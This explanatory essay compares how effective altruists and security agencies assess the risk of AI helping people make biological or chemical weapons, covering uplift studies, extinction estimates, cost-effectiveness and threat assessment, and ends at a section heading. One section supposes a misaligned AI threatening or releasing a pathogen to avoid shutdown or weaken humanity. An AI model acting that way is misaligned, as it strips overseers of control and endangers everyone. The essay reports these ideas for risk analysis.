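# Effective altruism, national security agencies and the risk of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons

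## What biological and chemical weapons are, and what AI could change

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Chemical weapons use poisonous substances. International treaties ban both. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn mainly from text. Since chatbots built on them came into wide use, governments, AI companies and outside researchers have been trying to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Effective altruists, who belong to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, worry most about an engineered pandemic that could threaten humanity's survival. Security agencies mostly worry about smaller attacks. Sceptics doubt that AI changes either risk much, because they think a lack of information was never the main thing holding attackers back.

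### The weapons

A biological weapon generally consists of an agent that causes disease and a mechanism for delivering it. Almost any harmful bacterium, virus or fungus could serve as the agent, according to *Biological weapons*, a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). So could a toxin, which is a poison that an animal, plant or microorganism makes. Some agents attack livestock or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using these weapons.

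The legal definition of a chemical weapon covers more than the gas shells people usually picture. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. Each counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty allows, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Under this "general purpose criterion", chlorine bound for a waterworks is an ordinary industrial good, but it is a chemical weapon if its holder means to gas people with it. AI developers face a related difficulty, because they cannot tell from the name of a substance whether a question about it is dangerous.

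How bad an attack could get depends heavily on whether the harm spreads by itself. *Biological Attack*, a fact sheet from the US National Academies and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), separates agents that pass from person to person, such as smallpox, from agents that do not, such as anthrax. Anthrax is still an infectious disease by the US health department's definition (HHS 2005), because the microorganisms invade the body and multiply there. But patients do not normally infect anyone else, so the toll depends on how many people the attacker exposes. With a contagious agent, the people exposed first may be a small fraction of those who eventually fall ill.

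Toxins fall between biological and chemical agents because living things produce them, but they are not alive and cannot multiply in a victim or spread to another. The OPCW counts toxins such as ricin as both chemical and biological weapons when someone uses them in violation of the treaties. Purely chemical agents include chlorine, which injures the lungs, sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin, and nerve agents such as sarin. They can kill a great many people in one place, but the harm does not spread beyond it.

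A mass-casualty attack kills or injures many people without threatening civilisation, and any of the agents above could in principle be used in one. A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event so large that governments and societies can no longer contain it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global biological catastrophe need not be existential, since humanity could lose much of its population and still recover. It is hard to see how anything but a contagious agent could cause a global or existential catastrophe, which is why effective altruists write much more about pandemics than about nerve gas.

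### From intention to attack

Policy documents usually describe an attack as a series of steps. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides the path to deliberate biological harm into planning stages and physical stages, and marks the point where an attacker has to move from planning to physical work. A slightly finer division has five stages: forming the intent to attack, planning the attack, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the agent, and delivering it. The same stages apply to a chemical attack. An attacker has to complete every stage, so making one much easier may not help if the next remains as hard as before.

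AI's possible contribution varies considerably by stage. On intent, Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, mentions that LLMs could help radicalise and recruit people, but sets this aside because the problem is not specific to biology. He adds that if AI makes laboratory work look more achievable, more people may try it, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds.

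The case for AI's usefulness is easiest to make for planning. A search engine returns documents, but an LLM can also combine many of them, explain the result to a beginner and, as Sandbrink stresses, raise points that the user did not know to ask about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, accepts that much of the relevant information is already on the internet. It claims that general-purpose AI lets novices find and understand that information faster.

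An LLM can advise someone on acquiring materials, but it cannot supply them. Biosecurity researchers discuss the purchase of synthetic DNA more than any other checkpoint, because that is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Many DNA makers compare orders with known dangerous sequences (a practice called synthesis screening), and unfamiliar-looking sequences designed by AI could make the comparison less reliable. In production, an AI laboratory assistant can explain why an experiment failed and suggest what to change, which raises hopes for legitimate science and worries about misuse. Claims about delivery are less detailed. Sandbrink includes dissemination among the things an LLM might help someone plan, but he does not elaborate.

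A DHS report of June 2024 warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). CBRN is the term governments use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The word "conduct" goes further than the research so far supports. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026), a review, concludes that AI gives real help but mainly with digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. Laboratory robots could lower that barrier, since they need instructions rather than manual skill.

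### Wider access and greater maximum harm

Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, wrote his 2023 paper mainly to distinguish two kinds of AI that people had been discussing together. He argued that LLMs may increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and predict how molecules will behave or propose new ones. A beginner would not get far with most of these tools, but he argued that they may increase the worst harm an expert could do. He set out the combinations in a grid, simplified below.

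| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | Most people cannot obtain a dangerous agent, and very few actors could do large-scale harm | More people can do what only a few could do before |
| With biological design tools | Skilled actors can do worse harm than before | More people can do that worse harm |

The distinction matters because the expected harm from such weapons over a given period depends on how many people try to use them, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. LLMs would mainly affect the number of attempts and the chance of success, while design tools would mainly affect the damage. Someone whose job is to stop the next terrorist attack will tend to focus on the number of attempts. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any ordinary disaster will care about the damage even if very few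 people could ever cause it.

Sandbrink's most alarming passage concerns that last term. Some biologists have hypothesised that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts. He wrote that if design tools allowed someone to overcome this trade-off, humanity might face pathogens worse than any in nature, including some that pose an existential threat. He considered such bioterrorism unlikely, because few people have the motive and it would take great skill, time and resources even with AI. He also thought that states might find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made their effects more predictable. In 2023, the tools could design only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, and he described the risks in general as still largely speculative.

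The two kinds of AI have since become less distinct, as he foresaw. He thought LLMs might let people operate design tools in plain language, or might eventually outperform those tools. AI agents, which are LLMs that can plan a task, run other software and act on the results, now do the first of these. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can operate specialised biological tools for users, which opens the tools to people with less training. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a group of LLM agents that guided junior researchers through successful gene-editing experiments. They also cite a case in which Claude, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, designed new proteins that worked when researchers tested them.

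So the bottom right cell of the grid is no longer purely hypothetical, at least for benign biology. How far this applies to weapons is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier these chat interfaces make the tools to use, and describe a continuing debate over whether AI mostly speeds up experts or mostly enables people with no expertise.

### Uplift, tacit knowledge and proxy tasks

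AI's contribution is usually called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The baseline is usually internet access alone. A chatbot that correctly answers a hard virology question gives no uplift if the user would have found the answer online anyway. To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people the AI system and a similar group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same task.

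People can disagree about how to interpret even a clear result. In an invented example, 2 in 100 novices (people without laboratory training in the field) complete a task with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 complete it with AI. The success rate is three times as high with AI, but 94 in 100 novices still fail. People on different sides of this debate tend to emphasize one fact or the other.

Uplift also depends on the user, so an average over all users would hide most of the differences. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain mostly information and troubleshooting, and to remain short of practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. States may gain the least in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement in a well-equipped state programme could matter more than a large one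 for a lone attacker.

Much of the disagreement about novices turns on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Sandbrink takes over a useful division of it from earlier scholars:

- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of handling a pipette. He expected AI assistants to leave it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a method that nobody has bothered to document but that an expert could put into words. An AI assistant might well supply these.
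- Communal tacit knowledge arises where several specialisms meet, so that no one person has all of it. Here too he thought AI could help, since a model can draw on many fields at once.

If he is right, whether tacit knowledge still protects the public depends on which kind a given step requires.

Researchers cannot test the risk directly by asking volunteers to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a study might break national security laws or the weapons treaties, and that publishing its results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless but similar enough to a dangerous task to be informative, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. Someone who can grow a harmless microbe has shown only a few of the skills an attack would need, and has not had to work in secret, handle anything dangerous or obtain controlled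 materials. But a test of one AI tool on one task may miss what a patient person could do with several tools together. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether present evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

### The agencies and the movement

A handful of government and international bodies recur in what follows.

- The DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office worked to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on the United States. A 2018 law put it on a full footing, but it no longer exists in that form: Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, reports that DHS has dispersed its staff and functions under a civil service coordinator.
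- The US intelligence community is the group of agencies, the CIA among them, that collect and analyse intelligence for the American government.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models from within the US Commerce Department. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, does similar testing for the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.
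- MI5 is the United Kingdom's domestic security service, with responsibility for countering terrorism and hostile states at home.
- The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and works with its member states to eliminate chemical weapons.

Effective altruism has no comparable official standing. It grew out of several communities in the 2000s, including people who wanted charities to show evidence of results and people who worried about the long-term dangers of technology. It took its name in 2011. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill have shaped much of its thinking. Its adherents hold that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, however distant the person. They compare causes by the size of the problem, how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and how much effort others already devote to it. That reasoning has led many of them to global health or animal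 welfare. Those who also give weight to future generations, a view known as longtermism, often put existential risks first. Only a small share of charities have ties to the movement, but biosecurity and AI safety are among the few fields where it has a large presence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker and one of the movement's main funders, paid for Jonas Sandbrink's doctoral research, according to his acknowledgements.

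## Why effective altruists see engineered pandemics as a threat to humanity's survival

Effective altruists who work on pandemics usually start from a view about extinction in general. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the idea of existential risk to academic debate in a 2002 paper. He argued that a catastrophe that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because survivors can rebuild and, over the following millennia, have descendants who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction may do more good than a large success on another problem.

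The argument has some force even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. About eight billion people are alive now. A project that lowers the chance that all of them die by 1 in 10,000 saves 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation, or on average over many such projects. Any single project will almost certainly save nobody, because the catastrophe would probably not have happened anyway. Many effective altruists accept that and would still choose such a project over one certain to save 100,000 people.

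But no project can reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 if the chance is already lower than that. So effective altruists need a reason to think the chance is at least that large, and most of the dispute is about whether they have one.

### Why contagion matters

Suppose each person who catches a disease infects two others. One case leads to two new cases, then four, then eight. The twentieth round of infections produces 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, new cases, bringing the total to about 2.1 million. If rounds are five days apart, that takes 100 days. If nothing slowed the spread, the thirtieth round would produce over a billion new cases. In practice, the spread slows as survivors become immune and frightened people stay at home.

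By contrast, an attacker who exposes 5,000 people to a nerve agent can hurt at most 5,000, and needs about twice the effort to hurt 10,000. With a contagious disease, the people infected can spread it to others without further effort from the attacker.

The same arithmetic can also shrink an outbreak. If masks or isolation reduce transmission so that every two cases lead to only one new case on average, a million new cases fall to about one after twenty rounds of infection. This is why some effective altruists put so much hope in simple protective equipment.

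Contagion alone is not enough to cause human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists good reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. There may also be a trade-off between how lethal a disease is and how well it spreads.

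Effective altruists think a disease could wipe out humanity. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. European diseases killed between 86% and 98% of some Native American peoples, especially where several diseases arrived at once. No known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment, but each exists somewhere in nature, and effective altruists worry that biotechnology might combine them.

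### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His total was 1 in 6, as Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review. That included 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for unaligned (or misaligned) AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. On these figures, an engineered pandemic is over 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe.

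Ord could estimate natural risks from humanity's survival over about 2,000 centuries. In an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he pointed out that a species facing a 1% risk of extinction every century would be very unlikely to last that long. The chance would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the chance would be about 14%, too high to rule out. Ord therefore also drew on how long similar species have lasted, and concluded that the natural risk of extinction must be below 0.1% per century.

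People now live closer together and travel more, which helps diseases spread, but they also have modern medicine. Ord could not tell which change matters more. He doubted that the risk had risen twentyfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. He thought that most of the remaining danger from natural pandemics lay in a collapse from which humanity never recovered. He relied on judgement for the final step to 1 in 10,000.

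Ord had no comparable record for engineered pandemics, and his 1 in 30 is a judgement from start to finish. He considered several developments:

- Laboratories have repeatedly let dangerous pathogens escape, and he thought even the highest level of containment inadequate for research on possible pandemic agents.
- The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and tried to make diseases more lethal and harder to treat. Ord knew of no state that had tried to build a pathogen to threaten all of humanity, but he thought the logic of nuclear deterrence might lead one to try.
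- Biotechnology was becoming cheaper and more widely available. The cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007.

The last of these worried him because the more people have access to a technique, the greater the chance that one of them wants to kill on a huge scale. His main example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve agents in the 1990s and tried unsuccessfully to weaponise anthrax. He asked what would happen once groups like that could create a pandemic.

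Ord did not claim much precision. The review *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are there "to show the right order of magnitude". An error of a factor of ten either way would still matter a good deal, since the danger could then be as high as 1 in 3 or as low as 1 in 300.

### What the risk would cost to reduce

Three years before Ord's book, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried to find out whether preventing extinction was a sensible use of biosecurity money. They estimated the risk in three ways and described all three as rough.

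The simplest estimate came from an opinion survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that these answers were subjective and probably unreliable.

Another estimate began with laboratory accidents. A 2015 risk study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific suggested that American research on potential pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to include other countries. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary but very conservative. This gave an annual risk of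 between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

For the remaining estimate, they used past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. In biological and chemical terrorism, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. They extended this pattern to attacks killing over five billion people, far beyond anything in the data. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, which gave an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gave 5 in 10 million.

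They used World Bank figures to estimate that $250 billion would pay for a century of health systems that meet international standards everywhere. They assumed this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably design it to defeat medicine. Following earlier work, they also assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, so extinction would mean losing on the order of 10¹⁶ years of life.

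The cost per life-year equals C ÷ (N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk removed. For ordinary attacks, they counted 50 life-years per death.

| Threat | Expected events per century | Loss per event | Risk removed | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 100 | 1–10 lives | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
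| Larger attack | 10 | 100–1,000 lives | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 lives | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, from laboratory research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, from past attacks and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

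Preventing extinction looks extremely cost-effective mainly because the calculation counts some 10¹⁶ future life-years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeated it with a discount rate that gives distant lives very little weight. At 5% a year, the survey estimate gives $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The estimates from past attacks ($190,000 to $500,000) and laboratory research ($330,000 to $16 million) are both above that threshold.

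The 2017 paper therefore supports the effective altruist case less firmly than its headline suggests. The case is strong under all the estimates for someone who values future generations as much as people alive now, but someone who mainly cares about people alive now will find it strong only if they believe the risk is above roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. Ord believes it is, but the two calculated estimates do not support that.

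The authors answered that their calculations rest on the past, and they thought the main danger was future technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. They also argued that doubts about an extremely low probability estimate should usually push it up, since there is little room for it to go down.

### How AI raised the priority

The fear that many people would gain this ability did not begin with chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an influential version of the argument in *Delay, Detect, Defend* in 2022. He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed to start a new pandemic single-handedly. He expected much of that information to come from well-meaning scientists. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement that also runs a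 podcast, that leading journals reward researchers for identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic, and that he saw no incentive nearly as strong to avoid such work.

Esvelt's figure of tens of thousands refers to people who already have the skill. If AI could supply part of it, the number would be larger. His approach is to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect new threats early and defend people against infection. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that SecureBio, an organisation that builds on his work, classes its AI work as "delay".

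Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026) that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline to acquire the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give such people an expert's ability.

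Amodei is less worried about a chatbot that recites facts than about one that works with a person of ordinary ability for weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong, as technical support would. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Because he runs the company that sells these models, he has evidence that outsiders lack, which also makes his account hard for them to check.

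Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that few violent people would choose a biological attack. It takes patience, may infect the attacker, and does not suit most killers' fantasies. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists have shown patience before, and that the motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack probably won't come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up across millions of people over several years.

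Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* objects that warnings like this rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Amodei's central scenario also falls well short of extinction. He writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", and a pandemic that killed ten million people would leave over 99.8% of humanity alive. His argument shows why AI might make a terrible attack more likely, but it does not by itself show that AI threatens humanity's survival.

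Amodei's main candidate for a biological threat to humanity's survival is mirror life. The large molecules in living things have a "handedness", so a bacterium built entirely from their mirror images would be unlike anything in nature. The immune systems of humans and many animals and plants might fail to recognise it. Nobody has made one, and scientists who warned about the idea in 2024 thought it might become possible within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that a far more capable AI could shorten that time.

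Snyder-Beattie, who now runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that releasing mirror bacteria would carry more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but probably not more than 80%. He had once put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after nearly all the scientists in the field agreed not to build them. He fears that researchers will stop just short of building the complete organism and that AI will later make the last steps easy.

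### A misaligned AI as the attacker

Some effective altruists also worry that an AI system, rather than a human, might decide to use a pathogen for its own purposes. A disease that killed people would not harm the AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that an AI might not have to release anything, because a credible threat could be enough to stop people from shutting it down.

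In the same conversation, Snyder-Beattie raised the more extreme possibility that an AI might take a very risky gamble and use biological weapons to weaken humanity, attack again, and rebuild afterwards. He said this sounded like science fiction, and Wiblin called the whole subject speculative. Amodei says that well-behaved AIs might not be able to protect people from a few badly behaved ones if the technology involved favours attackers.

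Sceptics can reasonably say that hardly any human wants to kill everyone, including themselves, but that objection doesn't apply to an AI with strange goals and no body to infect. The AI would still need goals that lead it to attack, and some way to get physical work done, through people or machines. The case for this worry therefore depends on a much larger argument about whether AI systems will become uncontrollable, and biological weapons are only one of several kinds an AI might use.

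### Snyder-Beattie's defence plan

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within the lifetimes of people now alive. Most of his programme's budget goes on prevention, such as better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and safeguards on AI models. His four-stage plan is for the case where prevention fails. It is meant to buy time until medicine catches up:

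1. Protective equipment. He wants large stockpiles of elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks that filter out about 99% of particles. If two people who meet both wear one, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of about 10,000.
2. Protected buildings. People have to take the masks off somewhere. Propylene glycol, a chemical in theatrical fog machines, can kill microbes in indoor air, and American industry already makes enough for all its industrial floor space and many homes.
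3. Detection. Laboratories would sequence the genetic material in sources such as wastewater to find unfamiliar pathogens. HIV circulated for decades before anyone noticed it.
4. Medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines and drugs, which he regards as the eventual way out.

He thinks a respirator could cost $10 and last 20 years in storage, so masks for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, which private donors could afford. He wants the plan in place in about two and a half years, partly because of AI. He thinks even a 10% chance that AI speeds up the creation of biological weapons would justify moving this fast. He also thinks the plan might deter a future AI from using a pathogen, since it would have less to gain if people could survive.

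Snyder-Beattie and Amodei disagree about how much defence can achieve. Amodei supports work on protective equipment and clean air but expects little from defence in the near future, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise a response. Snyder-Beattie concedes that an attack may cost a thousandth as much as the defence against it, or less, but he points out that microbes cannot get through walls or good filters, so a society willing to pay could protect most of its people.

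If he is right, the extinction risk is probably lower, and spending money on it is more worthwhile. The individual technologies are fairly ordinary, but it is harder to predict whether workers would keep power, water and food supplies running through months of a disease far deadlier than COVID-19.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks effective altruists have greatly exaggerated these risks. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he examines each of Ord's reasons for his pandemic estimates. He objects that Ord mostly recounts facts that sceptics already accept, and never shows how those facts support his estimate of 1 in 30.

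Thorstad agrees that laboratory accidents happen, but the thousand-page Gryphon Scientific study modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that twenty years of work in the Soviet programme had produced nothing that would change the outcome of even a battle. He also asks why a state would build a pathogen that could kill its own people when nuclear weapons offer a more targeted deterrent. Finally, he disputes the standard example of a group that wanted everyone dead, Aum Shinrikyo. Ord, Millett and Snyder-Beattie all say that it sought humanity's destruction, but Thorstad says the research record shows that it did not.

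He also uses the movement's own figures to argue against it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two calculated estimates come to between 1.6 in a million and 1.4 in 10,000 over a century. Ord's figure is roughly 240 to 20,000 times as high.

Readers responded in the post's comments to Thorstad's argument that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. One said the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier. The same reader noted that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that nobody can yet have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. Another reader agreed that the past is an imperfect guide but pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and found Ord's 3% estimate ad hoc. Elsewhere, critics have complained that Thorstad infers what "most experts"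 think from a handful of papers.

Thorstad seems right that Ord's published reasoning does not support 1 in 30 over, say, 1 in 300, but this does not establish that the true risk is negligible. The expected-value case also has some room for error. If Ord's figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would be 1 in 3,000, and a project could still in principle reduce it by 1 in 10,000. That reduction would be impossible if the figure were a thousand times too high, because the entire risk would then be 1 in 30,000.

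Thorstad has separately objected to the assumption that humanity will last 1.6 million years if it avoids extinction by disease, since other dangers would remain. If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 applied in every century, humanity could expect only about 500 more years. The future at stake would shrink from 10¹⁶ life-years to about 5 × 10¹², and every cost per life-year in the extinction rows of the table would rise about two thousandfold. The cost would still be cheap under the survey estimate, at $250 to $10,000 per life-year. Under the laboratory estimate it would be about $63,000 to $3.1 million, and most of that range is not cheap.

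Defenders reply that assuming a permanently high risk is more contentious than assuming a long future, and that even a modest chance of a long and safe future keeps the average high. They may be right, but the reply is most convincing to people already comfortable letting small probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what to do.

### What a survey of AI experts measured

A recent survey might seem to offer Ord some support. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise. On average, they gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by late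 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12%.

These numbers are higher than Ord's 1 in 30, and they cover five years instead of a hundred. But Saeri and colleagues use a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than one million deaths (about 1 in 8,000 people worldwide), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify on cost alone, and COVID-19 passed both numerical thresholds several times over.

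The category also combines pathogens with malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does not separate out biological risk. The survey is evidence that many AI specialists expect serious harm soon, but it does not estimate the chance of extinction from disease or any other cause. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, using a threshold of 800 million deaths, which is about a tenth of humanity and far short of extinction.

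## How security agencies assess the threat

Intelligence agencies usually start with the people who might cause a catastrophe, and seldom publish the probability of one over a century. A threat assessment is an official judgement of which actors intend harm, what they can do, and how confident the analysts are. Governments use it to decide whom to watch, what to protect and what to buy. Some of the disagreement between effective altruists and security officials arises because donors are making a different decision, which is how to choose between causes.

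### Actors, intent and capability

An actor can be a government, an organised group or one person. Analysts infer intent from what the actor says, plans and has tried before. Capability covers skill, money, equipment and materials. An actor with only intent or only capability poses little threat, such as an angry teenager without the means to hurt anyone or a national vaccine laboratory with no wish to.

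Analysts draw on informants, intercepted messages, allied agencies and public sources. They then judge how likely something is and how much confidence the evidence deserves, which are easy to confuse. An analyst might think that a group probably isn't working on a biological weapon, but have low confidence in that view because it rests on one informant, so a single new report could reverse it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, gives Congress a public assessment every year. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), ODNI judges that al-Qaeda and Islamic State still intend to attack the United States, but that the loss of leaders and plotters has badly weakened their capability to organise anything complicated. Both groups now put more effort into recruiting people who already live in the country.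 ODNI therefore thinks the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender, such as the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Teenagers were behind a significant share of the Islamist plots in the country that year.

A capable chatbot might help these people most, since they have the intent but lack almost everything else. But the attacks ODNI describes involve crude methods, such as ramming a police car with a stolen vehicle. An assessment based on their past behavior will give little weight to biological and chemical weapons, which they have hardly ever tried to make.

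### Small probabilities and vast harms

An agency could instead do what Millett and Snyder-Beattie did, and multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who would die. But the answer depends almost entirely on whose probability the agency uses. With a population of eight billion, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century gives about 2.7 million expected deaths a year, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate, 1.6 in a million over the same period, gives about 128. ODNI puts American deaths from synthetic opioids at more than 38,000 in the year to September 2025. An official who believed Ord's estimate might want to move much of the drug budget to pandemic defence, while one who believed Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate would hardly think about pandemics.

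Agencies also get little feedback on estimates that cover a century. ODNI concentrates on threats over the next year, so its analysts soon learn whether some of their judgements were wrong. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the UK government estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but that of malicious attacks over only two, because these threats change much more quickly.

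Security agencies and effective altruists also differ over whose lives to protect. Effective altruists try to count everyone equally, including people not yet born. ODNI works for the American government, and in its 2026 foreword it warns readers against thinking "that every problem in the world directly threatens us". Extinction would kill Americans too, but a national agency has no obvious mandate to weigh the 10¹⁶ future life-years that made prevention look cheap in the 2017 calculation.

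Effective altruists can reply that being unsure about a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. If an official gives Ord's figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right and assumes no risk otherwise, the expected toll is still about 27,000 deaths a year, not far below the toll from opioids. This is a strong reply, but a sceptical official can say that the same method would justify spending on any disaster for which somebody has produced a large enough estimate.

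Threat assessment works best on actors who talk, recruit and make mistakes, but a careful person working alone may do none of these before the first attack. Amodei's argument that a motive has to appear only once concerns this kind of attacker. Threat assessment also deals poorly with capabilities that nobody has yet. If AI allowed many more people to make a dangerous pathogen in three years, the list of actors to watch would grow suddenly, and a one-year assessment might not show the change until it had nearly happened.

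### AI in the annual assessments

ODNI's annual reports show AI becoming more important to American intelligence, although not mainly because of pathogens. Defense One (2026), a military news site, compared three editions. In 2024, ODNI described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and said it hypothetically could lead to new chemical weapons. It mentioned this alongside new materials that might make the Chinese or Russian military more competitive, so its concern differed from the one that dominates the public debate, that a novice could use a chatbot to make a weapon.

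ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) begins with almost the same statement of purpose as the 2026 edition but gives AI much less prominence. According to Defense One, by 2026 ODNI was treating AI more as something that affects all other threats, from China and Russia to terrorist groups, than as a separate threat.

The 2026 edition covers AI in a chapter on technological challenges, with quantum computing, and weapons of mass destruction in a separate chapter, with military, space and cyber threats. ODNI lists these weapons among its top concerns for the American homeland, along with organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism and competition between major powers. The example that follows is of China, Russia and North Korea developing new delivery systems that could strike the United States.

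### The Homeland Security report of 2024

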